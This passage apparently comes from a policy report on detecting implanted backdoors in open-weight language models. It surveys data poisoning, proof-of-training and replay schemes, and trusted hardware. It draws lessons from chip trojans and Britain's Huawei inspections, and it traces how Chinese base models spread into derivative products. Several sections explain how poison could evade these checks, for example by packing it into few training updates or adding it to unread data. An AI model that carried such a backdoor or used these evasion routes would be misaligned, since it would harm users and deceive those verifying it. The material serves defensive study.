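A few developers publish their training data and code as well as their weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such release from the Allen Institute for AI. The release covers models with 7 and 32 billion weights, and includes the text used at each stage of training, the code, the training logs and the intermediate checkpoints. Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 are other fully open models.

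Anyone who suspected an implant in Olmo could repeat the training. Training the 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Because of hardware noise, a rerun would not reproduce the weights exactly, but it would give investigators a reference copy free of anything that didn't come from the published data and code. They could save money by starting from a published checkpoint and repeating only the later stages, since fine-tuning and the other training after the base model took about nine of the 56 days.

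A rerun would copy any poison in the data, though, and the data are too large to read. Olmo's base models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. In the experiment by Anthropic and its British partners, 250 poisoned documents installed a backdoor. If someone hid that many in Olmo's data, each 1,000 tokens long, an inspector who read a million random passages of that length would have about a 4% chance of seeing even one. Software could search for odd strings, but poison that looks like ordinary careless code would be hard to separate from real careless code.

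Disclosed training data become much more useful once someone has found a trigger, because an investigator can search the data for it and see where it came from. A trigger on a scraped web page suggests that an outside attacker planted it, while one in examples the publisher wrote suggests that the publisher or an employee did. If the trigger isn't in the data, the publisher may have left out some data or edited the weights directly.

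### Letting auditors in

A publisher that won't release its data could let auditors read it under a confidentiality agreement, much as British inspectors have read the source code of Huawei's telecom equipment. The auditors could also examine training logs, interview employees and choose which records to see. Such an audit gives better evidence than a technical report because the publisher can't choose in advance everything the auditors see.

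Showing training records only to auditors is weaker than public release in one way, since a few auditors with limited time will notice less than thousands of researchers would. The auditors also need to know that the records describe the training that produced the released weights. A dishonest publisher could show them a clean dataset that it never used, or one that it used along with other data it kept hidden.

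### How a proof of training data works

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to check whether a model was trained on the data its publisher claims. The publisher computes a hash of every item in its dataset and combines the hashes into a single number, called a seed. A public procedure uses the seed to generate the model's random starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing one bit of the data would change both, so the publisher can't easily invent a different dataset afterwards that would have produced the same model.

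This also makes it harder to rig the random starting weights, as in the white-box backdoor by Goldwasser and colleagues, because the publisher can't pick the weights directly and can only try one seed after another.

During training, the publisher saves regular checkpoints. It then gives the verifier a transcript containing the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. The verifier recomputes the seed and runs three main checks:

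- A model does unusually well on text it has just seen. The verifier tests each checkpoint on a sample of the data from the segment before it and looks for this temporary improvement.
- The verifier measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints. An unusually large jump could mean that the publisher joined two different training runs together.
- The verifier retrains suspicious or randomly chosen segments and compares the results with the reported checkpoints, allowing for small differences.

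The new tests require about 1.3% as much computation as the original training if the verifier samples 1% of the data. Retraining segments requires additional computation. Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and also tested published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion weights.

Secretly added data are the biggest weakness. The memorisation test can't find them, because the verifier doesn't know what text to test. In one experiment, researchers added code equal to 5% of the data in a single segment. The weights moved suspiciously far in that segment, and retraining the segment gave a different result. But that 5% is about 25 million tokens, roughly 100 times as much text as 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each.

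Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It could miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, or a small direct edit to the weights. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, because the data don't exist in advance. This is a large gap for reasoning models, which depend on such training.

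The verifier also sees the publisher's data and weights. Shavit's answer, as described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), is to run the checks on a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust.

### Checking every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system meant to catch smaller additions by recording every update to the weights. Each record contains fingerprints of the data, the weights before and after the update, and the optimizer's internal numbers, which help determine the size of each change. The system signs the records and links them in a chain, so nobody can alter one later without breaking the chain. It then repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that the declared data and procedure give the recorded result.

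With this, training took at most 1.19 times as long in their main test, on a model with 2.02 billion weights. They measured the slowdown over only 100 million tokens on two graphics processors, so the result is weak evidence of the slowdown on a cluster of thousands. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the Alibaba model from the upload incident, is about 87 times larger than the test model.

The chance of catching a cheat depends on how many updates it affects. If each altered update has a 1% chance of a replay, the publisher escapes the replays with this probability:

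probability of escape = 0.99^(number of altered updates)

Poison spread over 250 updates would escape the replays only about 8% of the time, but the same documents packed into ten updates would escape about 90% of the time. Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared text evenly in their tests, so they didn't measure how well packed poison would evade the replays, or whether it would still install a backdoor. Replaying more updates would help but would take more compute.

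The replays run on the publisher's own machines, controlled by a scrambled program that Liu and Sharma assume the publisher can't forge or modify. Their formal proof allows for a stronger cryptographic link, but they used the scrambled program for speed. That assumption may be good enough for a contest between university researchers, but it is much bolder for a publisher with skilled engineers, full control of the machines and perhaps help from a government.

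### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust that program. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such a proof works. The publisher makes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes its data and weights without revealing them. It then rewrites the training calculation as a huge set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. The verifier sends the publisher random challenges that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. It can usually check the finished proof within seconds, without repeating the training.

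The proof is hard to make. *VeriLoRA* (2025) demonstrated proofs for models with up to 13 billion weights, but only for a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the base model fixed. Proving one step took two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving Olmo's 56 days of training on the same processors would take about 150 years. This estimate is crude. Full training changes every weight and would be harder to prove, but Xia and colleagues also list a system that proves a fine-tuning step in 17 to 31 seconds.

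In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid most of the computation by proving a test result instead of the training. The publisher commits to its weights, an auditor then chooses the test, and the publisher proves its model's score. Proving the main calculations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. This is useful when the weights are secret, but users of open weights can already do better, because the download fixes the weights and they can run any test they like.

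### Hardware-backed records

Trusted hardware is much faster. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that keeps the computer's owner from reading or altering what runs inside it. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and a remote user can trace that signature back to the manufacturer. In principle, a publisher could use this to show that running a particular training program on particular files produced the released weights.

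Large training runs don't fit easily inside the most widely available trusted execution environments (TEEs), which protect ordinary processors but not the graphics processors that do most of the computation. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a paper on privacy-preserving training, therefore leaves the heavy calculations outside the TEE and rechecks a random sample inside it. NVIDIA has extended the protection to its newer graphics processors.

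The buyer has to trust the chipmaker as well as the design. A buyer who distrusts a Chinese publisher may gain little from a signature made by a Chinese company's chip, and a Chinese buyer could say the same about an American one. *OVIG* (2026) adds that attackers may get around the isolation, for example by observing side effects of the computation.

Even a perfect training record would prove only which data and procedure the publisher used. If a publisher declared a dataset containing 250 poisoned documents and trained on it exactly as promised, every check would pass. A training record is therefore most useful when the data is public, because outsiders can then search the data and know that it is what the publisher trained on.

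### What publishers disclose now

The leading open-weight publishers disclose far less than they could about their training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, including data sources, energy use and safety tests. The average score was 41. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. Neither company submitted a report, so the researchers worked from public information.

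American publishers vary widely in how much they disclose. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 30. Meta's score had fallen 29 points since the previous year. These three companies were scored on Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, so their scores may not reflect what they disclose about newer models. The index measures how much a company discloses, not whether those disclosures are true, and many of its points are unrelated to hidden behaviours.

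Training data was among the topics that AI companies were most secretive about. They have good commercial reasons, because how they choose and clean data can give a model an advantage that competitors would like to copy. Listing sources also gives copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit, and Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. A Chinese publisher might have a further reason, since its data could show exactly how it trained a model to censor.

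It isn't clear that buyers reward openness. Four companies sell mainly to businesses. They include the three highest scorers, and they earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing information about data, computing and other inputs. This suggests that corporate customers ask for such information, although four companies are a small sample. But the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics companies are most secretive about. People who download weights for free have even less influence, because the publisher loses no sale when they go elsewhere.

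Since honest publishers have many reasons for secrecy, secrecy is weak evidence of an implant. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of honest publishers and 99% of dishonest ones keep their training data private. Secrecy then multiplies the odds of an implant by only 1.04, while a full release multiplies them by 0.2. If buyers or laws led most honest publishers to release their data, a refusal would be much more suspicious.

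## Lessons from untrusted chips and telecom equipment

Long before they worried about model weights, governments were buying products they couldn't fully inspect from suppliers they didn't fully trust. The United States has faced this problem with the chips in its weapons, and Britain with the Chinese equipment in its phone networks. Both spent many years and a lot of money getting better evidence.

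### A backdoor in a chip

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture that stays inactive until a rare condition occurs. The risk grew as chip factories became more expensive and most designers began paying another company, often overseas, to make their chips. The designer sends the factory a detailed layout of the circuit, then tests whether the finished chips work.

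Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) at the University of Michigan showed in *A2* what a dishonest factory could do with that layout. They assumed that the factory couldn't enlarge the chip or move its parts, but could use the small gaps between them. They placed a capacitor, which stores electric charge, in one gap and connected it to a wire that changes state when a program divides by zero. Each change adds a little charge, which then leaks away. Ordinary programs almost never divide by zero repeatedly, so the capacitor stays nearly empty.

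An attacker's program repeatedly divides by zero, which fills the capacitor faster than it leaks. On the finished chips, about 7 to 12 rapid changes were enough to fill it. The full capacitor then flips a single stored bit that determines whether a program has ordinary or complete control of the machine, so anyone who can run a program on the computer can take it over.

The trojan occupied less than 0.08% of the chip's area. It worked on all ten chips the team tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and none of five ordinary test programs triggered it. Measuring the chip's power use wouldn't have helped much, because the trigger drew at most 0.5 microwatts and the team's readings for the whole chip varied by up to 3 microwatts. Design-checking software would also have missed the trojan, because the factory adds it after those checks.

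Yang and colleagues ran these checks themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well an independent inspector would have done. They had also laid out the chip, a much simpler processor than the one in a laptop, and knew which wire to use. A real factory would have to identify that wire from the layout. Still, A2 shows that a rare trigger defeats the usual tests of a chip, as it does ordinary tests of a language model. In *R2D2* (2018), Hou, He and colleagues later proposed a way to detect trojans of this kind while the chip is running.

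### Trusted factories in the United States

The American government first tried to secure its most sensitive chips by controlling who made them. In 1990 the National Security Agency (NSA) opened a chip laboratory run by the American manufacturer National Semiconductor, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). That control became harder as chipmaking moved abroad. In February 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a warning called *High Performance Microchip Supply*. A speaker at a later U.S. House of Representatives hearing quoted its conclusion that the Pentagon had "no overall vision of its future microelectronics components needs". Erwin wrote in *Global industrial trends spell doom for defense* that the remaining American chipmakers saw the military as an undesirable customer.

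The Pentagon was by then setting up the Trusted Foundry programme, through which military projects sent their designs to production sites approved by the NSA. (A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs.) The Department of Defense planned to spend $30 million on the programme in fiscal 2005. The Defense Logistics Agency's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) lists $49 million for 2016 and a request for $87 million for 2018. The programme came to include trusted suppliers of design, packaging and testing too, as the Potomac Institute points out in another paper.

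Public evidence of actual sabotage was thin. Cohen (2007) testified that studies by the Institute for Defense Analyses had found "plausible instances" of real threats to chips, but said he couldn't give details in public, so outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone had found a trojan or had only worked out how someone might plant one.

The programme's main weakness was that it depended on a commercial industry the Pentagon didn't control. *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (October 2015), a report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, called future access to trusted leading-edge chips uncertain, partly because factories cost billions of dollars. That July, IBM, the Pentagon's sole provider of these chips, had transferred its chip business to GlobalFoundries, a buyer the Pentagon didn't choose. Federal News Network describes GlobalFoundries as based in the United States but foreign-owned.

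The Trusted Foundry budget of $50 million a year was too small for the Pentagon to build its own factory. Yang and colleagues cite a forecast that a production line for the smallest transistors would cost $20 billion by 2020, or 400 years of that budget. Circuits Assembly's *DoD Task Force Says No to Trusted Foundry* reports that a later Defense Science Board task force rejected a Pentagon-owned factory as too expensive. The task force recommended using commercial factories without relying exclusively on trust, and continuing research on tools to defend against supply-chain attacks. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had been funding work on detecting malicious changes to chips since about 2007.

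In October 2018, the Potomac Institute's *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* warned that the Pentagon was at very high risk of losing its only trusted source of the most advanced chips and had no plan for that loss. By May 2022, the Pentagon was moving to an approach it calls quantifiable assurance. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) records a Pentagon director's view that relying on a trusted supplier had failed.

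The new approach gathers evidence about a commercial chip at every stage from design to use. In Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023), Victoria Coleman, then chief scientist of the US Air Force, said this approach protects better against tampering, while a trusted foundry gives more confidence that classified designs stay secret. These goals are different, since a factory can keep a design secret and still make a defective chip. For users of open weights, only protection against tampering matters, because the weights are already public.

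After two decades, the Pentagon still uses trusted factories. GlobalFoundries has won a third ten-year contract for secure manufacturing, worth up to $3.1 billion, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*. In 2024, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the Pentagon relied both on trust in the maker and on evidence about the product, but lacked a comprehensive approach.

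### Britain's inspection of Huawei

The closest precedent for inspecting a distrusted publisher's model is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, England. It opened in November 2010 under an agreement between the British government and Huawei, the Chinese telecom company whose equipment British phone networks used. Huawei owned the centre, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, oversaw its technical work and had the final say on its programme.

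The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* describes how the centre worked. At the end of 2019 it had 39 staff, who needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They examined Huawei's source code and equipment, and normally reported their findings to the NCSC, the phone companies and Huawei at the same time. In 2019 they completed 42 product evaluations. The head of the NCSC chaired the oversight board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters.

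The auditors found lapses but no major concerns. In 2019, Huawei delivered 5 of 30 requested hardware items late, and it saw three reports on low-impact flaws before the government or the phone companies did. In 2020, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, 6 of 9 hardware deliveries were late, and a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The board didn't think the late deliveries had harmed the centre's work that year. Inspectors at a similar centre for AI models would probably also depend on the company they were inspecting.

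#### Matching the code to the product

Reading the source code is useful only if the product was built from that code. The inspectors therefore tried to compile Huawei's source code themselves and compare the result with the binary, the program that ran in British networks. If the two matched except for differences they could explain, they would know that the binary was built from the code they had read.

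Their first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's delivery team had sent only the code for features that British phone companies had bought. In December 2016, Huawei promised the full code and its build tools, and it appears to have supplied the code from 2017. Even then, Huawei's build process was so complicated and poorly controlled that the inspectors had matched only one product, a piece of broadband equipment, by the end of 2018. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2019 that no British phone company could use the matched version because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have.

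By the end of 2019, the inspectors could match eight product builds, but Huawei was still doing this as a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted it would last. Four phone companies were also using five versions of the same 5G base station, and the inspectors had to examine each version separately.

These problems look more like disorder than concealment, but they would have helped a company that had something to hide. The board also noted that linking the source code to the binary doesn't show whether the code is secure. Similarly, a perfect training record can't show that the declared data were harmless.

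#### Bad engineering and the 2020 ban

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* advised that the risks from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated", but the reports for 2018 and 2019 offered only "limited assurance". In 2018, the inspectors reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, including default passwords and basic programming errors that could let an outsider crash equipment. When Huawei fixed one group of serious flaws in 2019, it added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences.

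The NCSC didn't believe that Chinese state interference caused these defects. It described them as basic engineering failures that many different attackers could exploit. The same reasoning gives grounds to doubt that DeepSeek deliberately made its models easy to hijack. The finding is reassuring about the flaws as a group, but it can't rule out that someone planted one of them. A state that knew about the careless flaws could also exploit those without needing to plant any.

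The inspections also didn't lead directly to the ban on Huawei. In January 2020, the government let phone companies continue using equipment from high-risk suppliers under conditions that included the centre's inspections. In May, the United States tightened its restrictions on Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. Huawei had already begun replacing American components, and the inspectors expected the new designs to need much more hardware analysis.

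On 14 July, the British government announced that phone companies would have to remove Huawei equipment from the country's 5G networks by 2027. The NCSC advised the companies to stop buying certain products because it feared the American rules would prevent it from giving enough assurance about those products. On this account, the government acted because it expected to lose some of its ability to inspect the equipment, and it didn't claim to have found a backdoor.

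### How far the comparison goes

The table compares a chip from a suspect factory, Huawei's equipment and an open-weight model. A golden sample is a chip the buyer knows is free of trojans, the hardware equivalent of a clean reference.

| | Chip from a suspect factory | Huawei equipment | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sample | Possible, if the buyer can verify one chip | None from outside Huawei, but inspectors could rebuild some software | Usually none outside the publisher |
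| Destructive inspection | Can reveal the whole circuit, but ruins the chip | Possible for the hardware | Unnecessary, since anyone can read every weight |
| Design files | The buyer has the intended layout | Inspectors had source code and build tools | Data and code are usually secret, and no file says what each weight should be |
| Copying | Every chip costs money and may differ | Versions differed between phone companies | Almost free, and every copy can be identical |
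| Isolation | Hard, because other software depends on the chip | Hard, because a network has to carry public traffic | Fairly easy for text, harder for agents and code |

The clearest advantage models have over chips is that they can be copied. To inspect a chip fully, an engineer has to strip it layer by layer and photograph it with an electron microscope. This destroys it, so a clean result applies only to that chip. If a factory put trojans in 1% of its chips and an inspector destroyed 50 at random, the chance of missing all the altered ones would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Inspectors can examine one copy of a model as closely as they like and run thousands of copies at once. A matching digest shows that another user has the same weights.

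The comparison fails mainly because people can understand a chip's design. An engineer who finds an extra capacitor can ask what it is for, and has reason to be suspicious if it isn't in the layout. A model's weights have no equivalent layout. The A2 attack also involves an honest designer and a dishonest factory, so it is more like a stranger tampering with someone else's model than a publisher hiding something in its own.

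Huawei is a closer match to a model publisher because it both designed and built the product. The British inspectors who examined its equipment had an advantage that model inspectors would lack even with full access, because the same source code and build tools should produce practically the same program each time. Rerunning a large model's training doesn't reproduce the weights exactly, so a near match would be weaker evidence than the match the British inspectors were looking for.

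However, an untrusted model is easier to manage than untrusted telecom equipment. A phone company needs its supplier's updates, and Huawei's patches changed so much code that they created new inspection work. Downloaded weights don't change unless the user replaces them. A company can also run a model without internet access, but a mobile network has to be connected to be useful. Switching to another model may take days or weeks, whereas Britain allowed about seven years to remove Huawei from its 5G networks.

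### From chips to models: TrojAI

American intelligence agencies applied the idea of a hardware trojan to AI before language models became widely used. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for them, announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. Research teams competed to distinguish trained models with hidden backdoors from clean ones, and NIST hosted a public leaderboard. In a second phase, from 2022, teams worked on more types of AI and also tried to remove the backdoors.

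The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways of finding a backdoor. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it worked best on small models when the teams had reference models for comparison, and it became much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious output to find an input that would cause it. It needs far more computing power but was arguably the most successful method in the competition, especially as the models grew.

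Methods that worked for images often failed for text, and adapting them took a lot of work. The teams also found what they call natural trojans, which are weaknesses a model learns by accident. For example, if most of the cows in a model's training images are on grass, the model may rely on the grass to recognise cows, and an attacker could exploit this much like a planted trigger. Like Huawei's flaws, such a weakness doesn't show that anyone committed sabotage.

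Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models. They say traditional detection is "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because the number of possible text inputs is enormous and triggers can be based on ideas or the course of a conversation. This is a fair warning about searching through inputs, but it may be too pessimistic about detection in general. The programme's research ended before DeepSeek released R1, and Microsoft's later scanner avoided much of that search by looking for triggers in the model's own output.

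TrojAI also found no reliable way to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance. Its methods could reduce the threat, but a defender couldn't be sure that the backdoor was entirely gone. A user who finds a backdoor would therefore usually do better to replace the model than to repair it, although replacing it is much harder for a company that has built its own model on top of it.

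## How far other developers build on Chinese base models

Many companies have built their own models on someone else's, and most of the base models developers now choose are Chinese. An implanted behaviour in a popular base model could therefore reach people who have never heard of its publisher. The number of people it could reach is hard to estimate because the usual statistics count downloads, derivative models or tokens, not products.

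### Downloads, derivatives and tokens

Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing open models, puts the Chinese share of the past year's downloads at 41% in its spring report. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covered only language models, about 1,500 in all. By its count, Chinese models gained about 1.05 billion downloads in the year to March 2026, or 62% of the 1.7 billion for China, the United States and Europe together. Hugging Face's figure for nearly the same period was 41%. Much of the gap probably arises because the report mostly left out the many small models on Hugging Face that do jobs such as search and tagging.

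A download is any request for a model's files, whether a person or a program makes it. A company whose automated test fetches a small model 50 times a day would add more than 18,000 downloads a year, while a bank that copies a model once and uses it to serve a million customers would add one. Repeated automated downloads inflate the figures for small models in particular. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI and NVIDIA.

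Counts of derivative models show more directly which base models developers build on. Lambert and Brand found that 70% of new derivatives in February 2026 had a Chinese base, up from 10% in November 2023. Alibaba's Qwen family alone was the base for 69% of all new derivatives. The count relies on a tag that names the parent model. To reduce noise, Lambert and Brand excluded models with five or fewer downloads and copies merely converted to another format, but they think spam still distorted the figures for one month in 2024.

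Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 if it includes every model with a Qwen tag. Many of these must be experiments that hardly anyone uses, since about half the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads. But the count leaves out products that companies never upload and derivatives whose makers don't name the base model.

Tokens measure use more directly. Most of the published figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models. Lambert and Brand report that Chinese models had 72.7% of the tokens used on OpenRouter's ten most-used open models in January 2026. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reports a Bloomberg figure that covers closed models too. By July, Chinese models had about 60% of the tokens used by American companies on OpenRouter, compared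 with less than 10% a year earlier.

Low prices inflate a model's share of tokens. According to Fortune (2026), a million input tokens cost $0.14 on DeepSeek V4 Flash and $5.00 on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A company that spent $100 on each would get 714 million tokens from DeepSeek and 20 million from OpenAI, so DeepSeek would have 97% of its tokens but only half of its spending. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) estimates that revenue per token across the OpenRouter marketplace fell by about 60% as customers moved to cheaper models. OpenRouter's customers also shop around, and its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or run a model on their own machines.

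So this evidence falls well short of showing that most American companies use Chinese AI. But all three measures have risen steeply, and test scripts, spam and low prices seem unlikely to explain the whole rise.

### Products built on Chinese models

Some developers name their base model when they launch a product, and others do so only after outsiders notice. The last row of the table shows the reverse case, a Chinese release built on an American model.

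| Product | Developer | Base model | How the base became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | Rakuten (Japan) | DeepSeek-V3 | Users read the configuration file |
| Composer 2 | Cursor (US) | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | Users spotted references to Kimi, then Cursor confirmed it |
| Namazu | Sakana AI (Japan) | DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 3.1 or gpt-oss, depending on the version | Coverage of the launch named all three |
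| R1 1776 | Perplexity (US) | DeepSeek-R1 | Perplexity announced it |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | DeepSeek (China) | Meta's Llama | The name includes it |

In March 2026, Rakuten (2026) announced "Japan's largest high-performance AI model", whose training the Japanese government had partly paid for. The company said it had drawn on "the best from the open source community" but didn't name a base model. On its website, Rakuten also refers to "building these models internally".

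Within a day, users had opened Rakuten AI 3.0's configuration file and found the model type "deepseek_v3", according to King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026). The number of layers and other settings also matched DeepSeek's model. Rakuten had left out DeepSeek's licence, which requires anyone who reuses the model to keep the copyright notice. Rakuten added the notice after people complained.

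A configuration file describes a model's structure and doesn't show where the weights came from, so Rakuten could in principle have trained its own weights in DeepSeek's structure. The copyright notice and Rakuten's statement that it built on open-source work make that unlikely. Anyone can check this by comparing the two sets of weights, which are both public. If Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights, most of its own should still be close to them.

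Rakuten had been more forthcoming about an earlier model, RakutenAI-7B, which NVIDIA's catalogue lists as based on a model from the French company Mistral.

Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, didn't mention Moonshot's Kimi when it launched Composer 2. After users asked, it confirmed that the model was built on Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model had gone into the base.

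*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. Cursor chose it after comparing candidates on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming, how well they kept track of a program's state, and how efficiently they ran. It then trained Kimi further on a large dataset of mostly code, and finally with reinforcement learning on simulated programming jobs. This training was much more than a light fine-tune, because the reinforcement learning alone could change any of the model's roughly one trillion weights.

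### What a derivative inherits

A derivative model starts with all the behaviours of its base model. Further training reliably removes a behaviour only if something in that training works against it.

Developers who set out to remove censorship have had some success, as Perplexity did with R1 1776 and Sakana AI did with a newer model, Namazu. Lautier reports in *Le Japon lance Sakana Chat, son propre concurrent à ChatGPT* that Namazu's DeepSeek base refused 72% of politically sensitive questions, and that Sakana's further training cut this to almost zero without lowering scores on standard tests of mathematics, knowledge and programming.

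That figure covers only refusals, whereas R1's censored answers were mostly stock statements favourable to China. A derivative can therefore stop refusing and still repeat those statements. The removal may also be fragile, since compressing a version of R1 1776 brought some refusals back.

It is less clear what happens when a developer trains for something else, as Rakuten did for Japanese. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper, relays reports that the answers from Rakuten's model made Japanese users suspicious. Asked about the islands that Japan and China both claim, the model gave China's claim as well as Japan's, and asked about the war, it listed atrocities by the Japanese army. This is poor evidence of inherited bias, because a careful encyclopedia would include the same facts. The configuration file, rather than these answers, showed that the users were right about the model's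 origin.

Behaviours can also pass between models that share no weights through distillation, where a developer trains one model on another's answers. Rager and colleagues found political censorship in the 70-billion-weight model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Meta had no obvious reason to train that censorship into Llama, so it probably came from R1. But much of R1's censorship did not transfer, since the distilled model answered almost all the questions that Naseh and colleagues had collected from R1.

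A backdoor with a rare trigger should be harder to pass on this way. Suppose a developer distils a model using 100,000 ordinary prompts, and the trigger appears in one prompt in a million. The chance that none of the prompts contains the trigger is about 90%, and in that case the new model won't be trained on any example of the triggered behaviour. If the publisher does the distilling, though, it can include the trigger on purpose.

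Fine-tuning gives much less protection, because the new model starts with the weights that contain the backdoor. Ordinary training examples rarely include the trigger, so they do little to change the model's response to it. Experiments on planted backdoors support this. Retraining on an unrelated task only weakened MetaBackdoor, and customising a model activates BadBone.

Cursor's heavy training of Composer 2 on code might weaken a backdoor that affects code, but the vice-president's estimate that a quarter of the computing came from the base doesn't mean that only a quarter of the base's behaviours remain. An implant can be tiny compared with the rest of what the model learned, as the one by Fogel and colleagues was. An experimenter could measure directly how well a backdoor survives by planting one in Kimi K2.5 and repeating Cursor's training, but this would be very expensive at Cursor's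 scale.

### When the seller is not the publisher

A buyer who wants to avoid a particular publisher's weights can't rely on the seller's nationality. A Japanese company that refuses to buy from Chinese suppliers could still end up with a model built on Chinese weights by installing Rakuten AI 3.0, and an American one could do so by using Composer 2. King of Computer Media points out that Toyota, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and SoftBank had stopped their employees from using DeepSeek, and that Japan's privacy regulator had warned that DeepSeek stores personal data in China. Running Rakuten's model on one's own machine avoids the data-storage problem, but doesn't remove anything DeepSeek may have trained into the weights.

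The same policy would reject DeepSeek's Llama-based model, whose weights began at Meta. That might still be sensible, since DeepSeek trained the model afterwards and could have added a hidden behaviour. The risk depends on every developer who has trained or edited the weights, and a seller's headquarters identifies only the last of them. For the same reason, a restriction that covers third-party products built on a publisher's models can have a very different effect from one that covers only the publisher's own products.

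Statistics can also obscure which base a model was built on. Lambert and Brand assign each model to the country where its publisher has its headquarters, so downloads of DeepSeek's Llama-based model count as Chinese. They count derivatives by their parent-model tag, and Rakuten's own description of Rakuten AI 3.0 doesn't name a parent. The derivative figures are therefore least reliable for undisclosed bases, the ones a cautious buyer would most want to know about.

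A buyer who can download a model can read its configuration file and compare its weights with those of likely bases. With a hosted product, the buyer usually has to rely on the seller's word or on an accidental disclosure, like the references to Kimi in Composer 2. A contract could require the seller to list every base model and notify the buyer when one changes, but this would miss some influences unless it also covered training data. NVIDIA, for example, used some text generated by Chinese models to train its American Nemotron models.

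### Alternatives to Chinese base models

Developers who want to avoid Chinese weights have alternatives, and the best ones depend on the model size they need. These alternatives compete most strongly with Chinese models in the middle of the size range. In May 2026, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the most downloaded model with 10 to 50 billion parameters, and its gpt-oss-120b had about six times as many downloads as any other model with 100 to 250 billion.

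Gpt-oss-120b also stayed popular after its launch. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of other models of its size at the same age. Six months after its release, gpt-oss-120b had 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model in its class. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super started almost as strongly, and after two months it still had 11 times as many as the tenth-ranked model.

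Developers had much less choice among the largest models. Of the ten most downloaded models with more than 250 billion weights, eight were Chinese, and the other two were versions of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. This helps explain why Cursor, which wanted a very large base, used a Chinese one.

Chinese open models also led on quality in Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024 and was still ahead in January 2026. Chinese developers then kept up the pace of releases. Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) lists GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in July, and Qwen3.8-Max in August.

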